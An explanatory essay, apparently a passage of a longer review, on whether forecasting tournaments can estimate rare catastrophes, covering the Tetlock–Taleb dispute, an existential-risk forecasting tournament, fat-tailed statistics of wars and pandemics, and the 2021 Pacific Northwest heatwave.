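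The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score.) Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%.

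Tetlock and Mellers picked out the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for regular forecasters. Over more than 400 questions, the average scores of Tetlock's project were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the competing research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to secret information. Some of the margin over the analysts may reflect how the two groups combined their forecasts, since markets with few traders tend to combine forecasts badly.

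Tetlock found that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Luck alone could not explain this, although it will produce some winners in any contest with thousands of entrants. He attributes their success more to habits of thought, such as willingness to change their minds when the facts change, than to expertise.

His team also improved the forecasts by combining them and then moving the result away from 50%. If several people with different evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence supports a higher figure. A simple way to make this adjustment is to square the odds, so that 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or 84%. This works well in the middle of the range, but it would turn a 5% chance of disaster into 0.28%. The lower figure is reasonable if the forecasters have independent evidence against the disaster, but dangerous to rely on if they have all overlooked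 the same thing.

Researchers have less evidence about rarer and more distant events. Tetlock and his colleagues examined forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of slow, rare changes over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy tended to decline over longer periods, though at different rates for different subjects. The nuclear result suggests that some skill can extend to rare events, but both sets of forecasts concerned whether something would happen, not how much damage it would do.

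The Brier score is a weak test of forecasts of very rare events. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance, a forecaster who correctly says 0.1% will on average beat one who says zero by only a millionth of a point per question. Over a hundred such independent questions, there is about a 90% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster who said zero gets a perfect score.

### The case against single forecasts

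The public dispute began in the *International Journal of Forecasting* with the paper on single-point forecasts. Taleb and colleagues wrote it during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly in response to John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist who had warned against making decisions without reliable data. They thought that those forecasting the death toll and the critics who mocked the forecasts were making the same mistake. Averages of quantities like pandemic deaths settle so slowly, if at all, that a single predicted number describes the danger badly even when it turns out to be correct.

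A forecast can also change what it predicts. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases, said that infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues read this as a warning of what might happen if people did nothing, so comparing it with the eventual number would not test it fairly.

They do accept that people can forecast the survival function, which gives the probability that an event exceeds a given size, because each event above that size counts only once, no matter how large it is. If a loss exceeds €1 million in 20 years out of 100, the standard error of that 20% is 4 percentage points, however fat the tail. Because the Brier score also ignores how far an event exceeds the threshold, they consider it well suited to binary forecasts but useless for managing risk, where the size of the losses matters.

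The paper mentions tournaments only in passing, but harshly. It refers to "the 'superforecasting' masquerade", and a footnote says it is simply wrong to assess tails with sports-like contests instead of extreme value theory.

### Hits, false alarms and hidden probabilities

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), replied that they had never tried to estimate tails. IARPA had asked for better answers to questions about the near future, and they had delivered those. They compared Taleb's complaint to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still cannot see predators miles away. Better forecasts of small naval clashes might, for example, give early warning of a war between the US and China.

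Their main argument uses signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish real signals from noise. As with tests of new chemicals, a lower threshold for raising the alarm catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. More skilled forecasters can catch the same share of dangers with fewer false alarms, as these rough figures for tournament questions illustrate:

| Real dangers caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, regular forecasters |
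|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the two programmes are complementary. Tetlock's group tries to reduce false alarms at every level of caution, while Taleb argues for choosing a more cautious level. But Taleb might not care about this reduction, because by the group's own figures, skill makes little difference when forecasters must catch nearly every disaster. If 10 out of 1,000 worrying situations will end in disaster, superforecasters who catch half of the disasters raise about 160 false alarms, compared with about 310 for regular forecasters. If both must catch 99%, the numbers are about 890 and 950. These figures also assume that skill on ordinary questions carries over to disasters, which nobody had tested.

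The reply also argues that nobody can choose a threshold without judging probability. Suppose a precaution costs €1 billion and would prevent a loss of €100 billion. Paying for it makes sense on average only if the loss is more than 1% likely, so an official who pays is acting as if it were. Taleb and colleagues had acknowledged that "there are frivolous risk claims" and called for precaution only against systemic harm from multiplicative processes, in which damage spreads and grows. Tetlock and colleagues ask how implausible a story about such harm must be before even Taleb would ignore it. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Mathematics can be used to work out what follows if a process is multiplicative, but not whether a particular story about one is credible. The verdict on modified crops depended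 on biology for the same reason.

They also ask what a US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If preparations cost $50 billion and would save $1 trillion in a pandemic, they are worthwhile above a probability of 5%, so the new forecast changes the decision. If they would save $10 trillion, they are worthwhile above 0.5%, and the president should have made them before the briefing. The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which precaution is worthwhile, and for the worst catastrophes that probability is far below the 10% to 90% range in which superforecasters have proved accurate. But a government that faces many such threats has to decide which to address first, and for that it needs some idea of which are more likely.

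### The loss above a threshold

In the rejoinder, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out the difference between a probability and an expected loss as a formula. Let X be the size of a loss and K a threshold. The expected loss from events above K is

G = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity,

where P(x) is the survival function. The first term is what the events would cost on average if each caused a loss of exactly K. The integral adds whatever they cost beyond K. A person who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the size that defines it calculates the first term and leaves out the second.

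For a power law, P(x) = (L/x)^α, and for α above 1 the integral equals K × P(X > K) divided by α − 1. The total is therefore α/(α − 1) times the first term, the same ratio that relates expected shortfall to value at risk. If a loss has a 2% yearly chance of exceeding €1 billion, the first term is €20 million a year. The total depends on the tail:

| Tail exponent α | Total divided by first term | Expected yearly loss from events above €1 billion |
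|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | €30 million |
| 2 | 2 | €40 million |
| 1.5 | 3 | €60 million |
| 1.1 | 11 | €220 million |
| 1 or below | infinite | infinite |

A forecaster who gets the 2% exactly right still does not know which row applies. The probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. If wars become half as frequent but four times as deadly, a forecaster can correctly predict fewer wars while the expected number of deaths doubles.

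Taleb and colleagues go further and claim that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about the expected loss, which is too strong. If α stays the same, the expected loss is proportional to the probability, so someone who learns that a war is 4% likely instead of 2% should double their estimate of expected deaths. But the formula does show that an error in α can matter much more than an error in the probability. Raising the probability from 15% to 17% increases the expected loss by 13%, while lowering α from 1.2 to 1.1 increases it by 83%.

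Their new result concerns the reverse calculation, which starts with a probability and finds the size that has that probability of being exceeded. For a power law, this size is proportional to the probability raised to the power −1/α. Halving the probability increases the size by 26% at α = 3 and by 88% at α = 1.1, and quadruples it at α = 0.5. If the probability is itself uncertain and could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average size can be infinite. An analyst who can confidently rule out probabilities below some level avoids an infinite average, but may still be left with a range of sizes too wide to use.

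The rejoinder is less convincing on the practical value of forecasting. Taleb and colleagues ask why superforecasters depend on public money and donations instead of getting rich from betting. But a skilled forecaster of politics may find no market large enough to bet in, and a government can value an answer that no investor would pay for. They also point out that European regulators banned firms from selling ordinary investors binary options, which are bets on whether a price will pass a threshold, but a ban on sales to amateurs is weak evidence about whether a government can use a probability.

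Their better question is what an official would do differently if the estimated chance of conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Usually the official would change nothing, unless some precaution became worthwhile at 16%. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* reports that Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, took a different approach on a panel with Tetlock. She assumes that disasters will happen and judges disaster managers by the harm they avoid, such as whether 4,000 people die or 100,000. Her view is close to Taleb's, but managers still have to decide where to put hospitals and supplies before a disaster, and forecasts can help them do so.

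Each side also demanded a kind of proof the other considered irrelevant. Tetlock and colleagues had challenged Taleb to publish the returns of his tail-hedging strategies. The rejoinder dismisses this as a request for a single track record, which it argues proves nothing about mathematics, and says that qualified investors could always see the results.

### Could binary forecasts describe a tail?

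Taleb and Tetlock tried to reconcile their views in a joint 2013 paper, but by 2022 they disagreed about what they had written. Tetlock thought they had called the two approaches complementary, while Taleb thought they had denied this for fat-tailed quantities.

One way to combine the approaches is to ask forecasters about losses of several sizes. If they put the yearly chance of a loss above €1 billion at 2% and of a loss above €10 billion at 0.16%, the two answers imply a tail exponent of about 1.1. Tetlock and colleagues accept that assessing tails would require something like this, with forecasters giving whole probability distributions. They would also replace the Brier score with a logarithmic score, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave zero probability to a disaster that then occurred would receive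 an infinite penalty, compared with 1 under the Brier score.

But the method requires people to judge very small probabilities accurately. If the second answer were 0.2% instead of 0.16%, the implied exponent would be 1 and the expected loss infinite. No tournament has shown that people can tell 0.16% from 0.2%. Any extrapolation beyond €10 billion would also assume that the same power law holds there, so the forecasters would face the same problem as an engineer with a short flood record.

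Tetlock concedes much of this. He and his co-authors expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call ordinary tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the final outcome are hard to find. Taleb and colleagues concede that frequencies can be forecast and that some claims of risk are frivolous, but they offer no way to identify the frivolous ones without judging how likely the claimed risks are.

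### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own group, and later debated the other group. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could win money for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

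The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasts made in 2022, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. This works if careful people tend to converge on the truth, but if everyone shares a mistake, participants are rewarded for predicting it.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts' median estimates for 2100 were 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters' were 9% and 1%. Judging by the medians, the groups also disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction, with experts putting the chance at about three in ten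 and superforecasters at about one in nine.

Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, lists the superforecasters' medians for particular causes:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
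| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as artificial intelligence to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Anyone who ranked the dangers only by their probability of causing a catastrophe would miss this reversal, and Taleb warns about this kind of error. The reversal is visible in the binary forecasts only because the organisers asked about both catastrophe and extinction.

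It is unclear how much weight the smallest estimates deserve. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters because they are more used to thinking about such probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead author said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

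About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The gap between the medians may therefore partly reflect who took part and who stayed, rather than what specialists know.

### Why few people changed their minds

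Four months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. Learning that many well-informed people disagreed with them should have brought the two sides' estimates closer together. The researchers think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome could soon prove them wrong. For example, the participants most worried about artificial intelligence made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

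Some participants blamed the format. They debated in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others thought the teams encouraged loyalty to a side.

In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later tested a more cooperative format. They paid experts and forecasters with opposing views on the risk from artificial intelligence to understand each other's positions and exchange their strongest arguments. Again neither group changed its long-term estimates, but the participants did agree on questions, to be settled by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. Their estimates were also closer for later centuries, and for 2500 and beyond both groups put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 30% to 40%, so much of the dispute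 was about timing. The slow format of the first tournament cannot fully explain why people kept their views, since they also kept them under a better format.

### Checking the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, as it had in the IARPA contest.

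Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and much more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air. They also underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. This is one of the few events that happened after the forecasters had considered it very unlikely, and the experts' estimate was better. A single case cannot show that experts generally estimate rare events better, especially since superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to fast progress on several related questions.

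Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. The rule that nothing will change scores well in quiet years and fails in the year of a disaster, so three years without a catastrophe could not show who was best at predicting one.

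Accuracy on short-run questions did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. When they divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy, the more accurate groups gave neither consistently higher nor consistently lower estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. The finding therefore supports neither the experts' 6% chance of extinction nor the superforecasters' 1%. It is also weak evidence that short-run accuracy and long-term estimates are unrelated, because there were few questions and most participants had similar scores.

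Participants with higher reciprocal scores, who were better at predicting other people's answers, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may simply know each other's opinions well. Another group of questions, including some about pandemics and the use of nuclear weapons, will have answers in 2030.

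## Whether wars and pandemics have fat tails

Taleb's complaint that people can infer little about a loss from its probability matters most if wars and pandemics have tails as fat as he believes. Historians have estimated the deaths from hundreds of past wars and epidemics, so statisticians can test that belief. They agree that neither wars nor pandemics are close to thin-tailed, but disagree about whether the tails follow a power law and whether wars have become smaller since 1945.

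### Richardson's law

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker pacifist, collected data on "deadly quarrels" ranging from murders to world wars. He claimed that the sizes of wars between 1820 and 1945 followed a power law, now called Richardson's law, and that wars broke out at random with the same probability every year. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) gives his exponents as roughly 2.4 for quarrels with up to about 1,000 deaths and 1.5 for larger ones. These are density exponents, so the tail exponents are 1.4 and 0.5. Taken literally, these exponents imply that the mean size is finite for the smaller quarrels but infinite for the larger ones.

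In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts battle deaths and includes only wars with at least 1,000 of them. The deadliest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million. For wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, Clauset estimates a density exponent of 1.53, equivalent to a tail exponent of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. With this exponent, a war ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times as rare. New wars began every 1.9 years on average, and the gaps between them are consistent with a constant yearly probability of a new war.

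Only 51 wars are large enough to be included in the power-law fit. Their sizes could plausibly have come from a power law, but 51 wars are too few to rule out every other curve with a similar shape.

### A mean that the world's population keeps finite

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses a much longer record, covering 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each caused more than 3,000 deaths. The record includes civil wars, civilian deaths and some mass killings by dictatorships. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest conflicts and found a shape parameter of 1.5 to 1.6, which means a tail exponent of 0.63 to 0.67. That implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because deaths cannot exceed the world's population.

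To deal with this, they stretch the scale near the upper limit. If L is the smallest death toll they consider, H is the world's population and Y is the number of deaths, the transformed value is

φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

With H at 7.2 billion, the population in 2015, and L small enough to ignore, the transformation has these effects:

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths | Transformed value |
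|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 72.4 million |
| 19% | 1.37 billion | 1.52 billion |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 99% | 7.1 billion | 33 billion |
| 100% | 7.2 billion | infinite |

The transformation barely changes the death toll of any war on record, since none killed more than about 19% of humanity. But the transformed values have no upper limit, so an analyst can fit an ordinary power-law tail to them and then convert the fitted curve back into deaths. The resulting distribution has a finite mean, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean.

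With past death tolls adjusted to today's population, conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths have a recorded average of 17.7 million deaths and a shadow mean of 36.9 million. Depending on the threshold, the shadow mean is 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded average, or 1.6 to 7.5 times without the population adjustment. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the true mean is at least 1.5 times the average of past wars.

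Correcting the recorded average upward makes sense when the record is short and fat-tailed, but the size of the correction depends on wars that have never happened. With a tail exponent of 0.63, about three fifths of the corrected average, or shadow mean, comes from wars that would kill more than 19% of humanity. If the power law stopped holding below that level, the true mean could be much closer to the recorded average.

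Errors in the historical record are less of a problem. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to 10% of the larger conflicts 100,000 times, and the shape parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples. Using the lowest or highest death tolls also made little difference. These tests show that a few bad estimates do not produce the fat tail, but they can't show how far it extends.

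### Could the long peace be luck?

No war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War in size. Some historians call the period the long peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it was part of a much longer decline in violence. If he is right, a curve fitted to all past wars overstates today's danger.

Cirillo and Taleb reply that the peace has not lasted long enough to show whether large conflicts have become rarer. In their record, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of a gap of at least 60 years. They also found no trend in the frequency of large conflicts since 1500.

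Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace could have arisen by chance. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. He kept the starting years of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. He repeated this many times, and 62% of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940.

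That 62% is the chance of such a peace at some point in 181 years. The chance of one in a particular period is much lower. The Correlates of War data contain 38 interstate wars since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the probability of five or fewer large wars would be about 6%. If nuclear weapons or the United Nations gave a reason in advance to expect fewer large wars after 1945, 6% is the more relevant figure and fairly good evidence of a change. If people chose the period because it turned out to be quiet, 62% is the fairer figure.

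Clauset also calculated how long the postwar peace would have to last to stand out clearly from chance. If large wars keep starting at the postwar rate, it would take about 100 years from 2003. Even with no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started another war that is large by this definition, but one war is little evidence about the rate. If the underlying pattern of wars has not changed, Clauset puts the chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War at 43% per century.

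### Searching for the year when wars changed

A change-point analysis estimates when a process changed, rather than only testing whether a constant process could have produced the data. The analyst divides the wars at each possible year in turn, fits one curve to the earlier wars and another to the later ones, and finds the division that makes the data most probable. Since two curves always fit at least as well as one, the analyst must also check how often a constant process would produce an equally large improvement by chance.

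Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, did this for the same 95 interstate wars. Their curve describes wars of all sizes, not just the tail. The probability that a war causes at most z battle deaths is

[u/(1 + u)]^a, where u = ((z − 1,000)/μ)^θ.

Here μ sets the scale, and the parameter a mainly affects smaller wars. For very large wars, the probability of exceeding z falls as z to the power −θ, so θ is the tail exponent. All three parameters can change at the break.

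The most likely break is 1950, the year the Korean War began. The upper quartile, the size that a quarter of wars exceed, falls from about 63,500 battle deaths before that war to about 14,900 after it, though the uncertainty interval is very wide. This fall is statistically significant, but the fall in the median is not.

The date is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by the same group pointed to 1965, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's article *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) gives 1950 as the best estimate from the war data alone, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. Adding the frequency of the word "anti-war" in millions of books moved the best estimate to 1965. This assumes that attitudes in books and deaths in battle changed in the same year, and nobody knows whether they did.

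Fagan and colleagues allowed for more than one break and included civil wars and other conflicts alongside wars between states. In the Correlates of War data they found breaks in 1913 and 1946. The second break supports the idea that wars became smaller after 1945, but the two together suggest that the world wars belonged to an exceptionally violent period, so the years since may be a return to the nineteenth-century pattern rather than a new era.

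Their method often finds breaks that don't exist. When they tested it on simulated power-law data with no breaks, one version correctly reported none in only about 55% of trials, and another found three or more in over 60%. They therefore trust a break only when both versions find it, as they do for 1913 and 1946. *Pi-Change* (2026) also recovers the two main breaks with a newer algorithm, but the researchers used the major wars to specify where breaks were likely, so the result doesn't independently confirm them.

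These studies conflict with Clauset's less than they seem to. He found that the record does not rule out a constant process, and he says that a modest change could have occurred. The Oslo group found that a process with one break describes the record better. A drop in the size of wars also reduces the risk of the very largest ones by a smaller factor. If every war since 1950 were about 4.25 times smaller than it would have been before, which matches the fall in the upper quartile, and the tail exponent were still 0.53, the chance that a war exceeds any very large size would be only 2.15 times lower. Clauset's 43% chance per century of a war on the scale of the Second World War would fall to about 23%. If the tail has also become thinner, as the Oslo group's fit suggests, the risk has fallen further, but the change in the tail is the hardest to measure.

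### Deaths or deaths per head

Much of the dispute depends on whether to count deaths or to divide them by the world's population at the time. Using Cirillo and Taleb's central estimates, the choice has these effects:

| Conflict | Estimated deaths | The same share of 7.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 1.35 billion |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 390 million |
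| First World War | 15 million | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 228 million |

The Second World War killed more people than any other conflict in history, but the Three Kingdoms wars killed about six times as large a share of humanity. Rescaling death tolls by world population makes old wars larger, so it tends to make the present look more peaceful. It also makes a long peace more surprising. With rescaled tolls, conflicts with more than 5 million deaths were 35 years apart on average, and the chance of a 60-year gap between them falls from 52% to 18%.

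Several change-point results depend on whether researchers divide war deaths by world population. Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel compared wars before and after 1945 and 1950, and found a decline from 1950 only in battle deaths per 100,000 of the world's population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that other studies with broad samples of wars also place a possible break around 1950. When Fagan and colleagues divided by population, they found more possible breaks, including 1883 and 1994, but their two methods agreed less often. They think one break in the 1950s probably reflects a sudden change in population growth rather than a change in war.

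Pinker prefers deaths per head because they show how likely a person alive at the time was to be killed. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that everyone adds equally to the violence, wherever they live. If Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would have to become deadlier for the rate to stay the same. The world's population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it would make almost any constant series of wars appear to decline. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries likewise makes war look rarer whenever new countries become independent.

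Both measures are legitimate. Deaths per head are better for judging whether people now live more safely than their ancestors did. The better measure for estimating how many people the next great war could kill depends on whether wars get larger as population grows, and Clauset found little evidence that they do so in simple proportion.

### How a war becomes large

A power law is easier to trust beyond the data if some mechanism could produce it. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in yearly battle deaths between 1946 and 2008. They divided each year's deaths in a war by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. A factor of 10 means deaths rose tenfold, and a factor of 0.1 means they fell to a tenth.

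In civil wars, large rises and large falls in annual deaths were about equally likely, but the rises add more deaths than the falls remove. In a war with 1,000 deaths a year, a tenfold rise adds 9,000, while a tenfold fall removes only 900. Two tenfold rises in a row bring the total to 100,000 a year. A few wars can therefore become enormous even if wars have no general tendency to escalate.

When the researchers left escalation out of their simulations, the wars did not grow as large as real ones. When they included it, they could reproduce the sizes of civil wars since 1946 and of interstate wars over two centuries, though they had to assume larger swings in intensity for the interstate wars. A war's duration explained little of its size.

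Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly the next year, which limits their total size. Clauset and colleagues found no such limit for interstate wars, which appear to keep a risk of further escalation. But the yearly data include only 22 conflicts that were not civil wars, none of them close to the size of the Second World War. This escalation mechanism makes Richardson's law more believable for wars of the sizes already seen, but it cannot show whether a war that had killed a billion people would keep growing or run out of soldiers, weapons or functioning governments.

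### Epidemics and the lognormal alternative

Pasquale Cirillo and Taleb extended their method from wars to epidemics in 2020. They collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19, and again found a tail exponent of about 0.6. They concluded that pandemics are extremely fat-tailed and that the average of past death tolls is nearly useless for managing the risk.

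The physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same data in 2021. He agreed that they were compatible with a power law, but found that other curves fit them equally well. Epidemics he simulated from a lognormal distribution were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. Far enough into the tail, a lognormal's probabilities fall faster than any power law's.

An illustration shows how little separates the two curves within the data and how much separates them beyond it. Suppose both put 20% of epidemics above 1 million deaths and 5% above 10 million. The power law then has a tail exponent of 0.60, close to Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. The lognormal has a median of about 90,000 deaths. Ignoring the limit set by the world's population, the share of epidemics that exceed larger sizes is:

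| Deaths | Power law | Lognormal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in 80 | 1 in 139 | 1.7 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 320 | 1 in 1,740 | 5.4 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 840 | 1 in 14,600 | 17 |

Among 72 epidemics, the power law predicts that 0.9 on average would kill more than 100 million people, and the lognormal predicts 0.5. At least one epidemic, the Black Death of the fourteenth century, may have killed that many, which is consistent with both predictions. Estimates of its death toll range from 75 million to 200 million, at a time when the world had about 400 million people. The same share of 8 billion people would be between 1.5 billion and 4 billion.

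Marco Marani and colleagues published a much larger dataset in 2021, with several hundred epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths divided by the world's population and by the number of years it lasted. The fitted tail exponent was 0.71, which implies a slightly thinner tail than Cirillo and Taleb found but still an infinite mean if taken literally. This supports a very fat tail, but the data begin after the Black Death, and the two exponents do not measure quite the same thing because intensity also depends on how long an epidemic lasts.

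Marani and colleagues also found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. They estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–20 has ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% since 1600, and that one would now be expected about once every 400 years on average. They warned that new diseases passing from animals to people could raise the yearly chance of extreme epidemics up to threefold in the coming decades. An analyst who combines all periods, as Cirillo and Taleb did, learns about the distribution of epidemic sizes but can't assume a constant frequency.

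### What holds for either curve

Past averages are not much more reliable under the lognormal. In the example, its mean is about 5.4 million deaths, 60 times its median, and 92% of epidemics fall below the mean. It would take about 15,000 epidemics to reduce the typical error of a sample average to half the true mean. Taleb's warning about averages therefore still holds despite Corral's criticism. So does much of his case for limiting exposure, because it does not require an exact power law.

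The mean, however, depends on the choice of curve. With deaths capped at 8 billion, the power law in the example gives a mean of about 18 million deaths per epidemic, more than three times the lognormal's. A government that multiplied either mean by the number of epidemics it expected could badly misjudge the value of prevention.

A quiet period is also weak evidence of safety under both curves. In the example, both curves put 5% of epidemics above 10 million deaths, so there is a 36% chance that 20 epidemics in a row all stay below that size. The long peace is weak evidence of a lower risk of war for the same reason, although some change-point studies give independent reasons to think the risk has fallen.

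The two curves give probabilities for a pandemic with 100 million deaths that differ by less than a factor of two, so planners can prepare for one without settling which curve is right. For an epidemic that kills billions, the estimated probability depends largely on the choice of curve, and estimating the probability of human extinction means extrapolating even further beyond the data. More records of medium-sized epidemics would improve estimates of how often epidemics kill a million people, but they would not show whether the same curve continues to a billion.

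## How tail estimates fared when the next extreme came

When a temperature, market loss or earthquake exceeds everything on record, researchers can compare it with the estimates made beforehand. They mostly study events that surprised people, so famous failures alone cannot show how often tail estimates fail.

### A temperature above the fitted maximum

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and western Canada broke records by margins that surprised many climate scientists. The village of Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C. Carbon Brief's *The causes and impacts of Pacific north-west's brutal 2021 heatwave* notes that Canada's previous record, from 1937, was 45 °C. The European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 killed far more people but broke records by smaller margins.

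Philip, Kew and colleagues studied the 2021 heatwave for World Weather Attribution in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heatwave on the Pacific Coast*. They averaged temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the hottest day of each year. That day reached 39.7 °C in 2021, while the highest value from 1950 to 2020 was 34.0 °C. The group's usual model, whose location parameter shifts with global temperature, fit those 71 earlier years very well. But its shape parameter γ was about −0.4, which put the upper limit for 2021 at 35.5 °C, give or take 1.3 °C, so the model gave the heatwave a probability of zero.

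With the scale σ at about 1.7 °C, changing only γ from −0.4 to −0.2 would move the limit from 4.3 °C to 8.5 °C above the location μ. This would raise the limit from 35.5 °C to about 39.8 °C, just above the temperature that occurred. Seventy-one yearly maxima are too few to distinguish these two values of γ reliably, so no one could tell from them whether such a day was impossible or only very rare.

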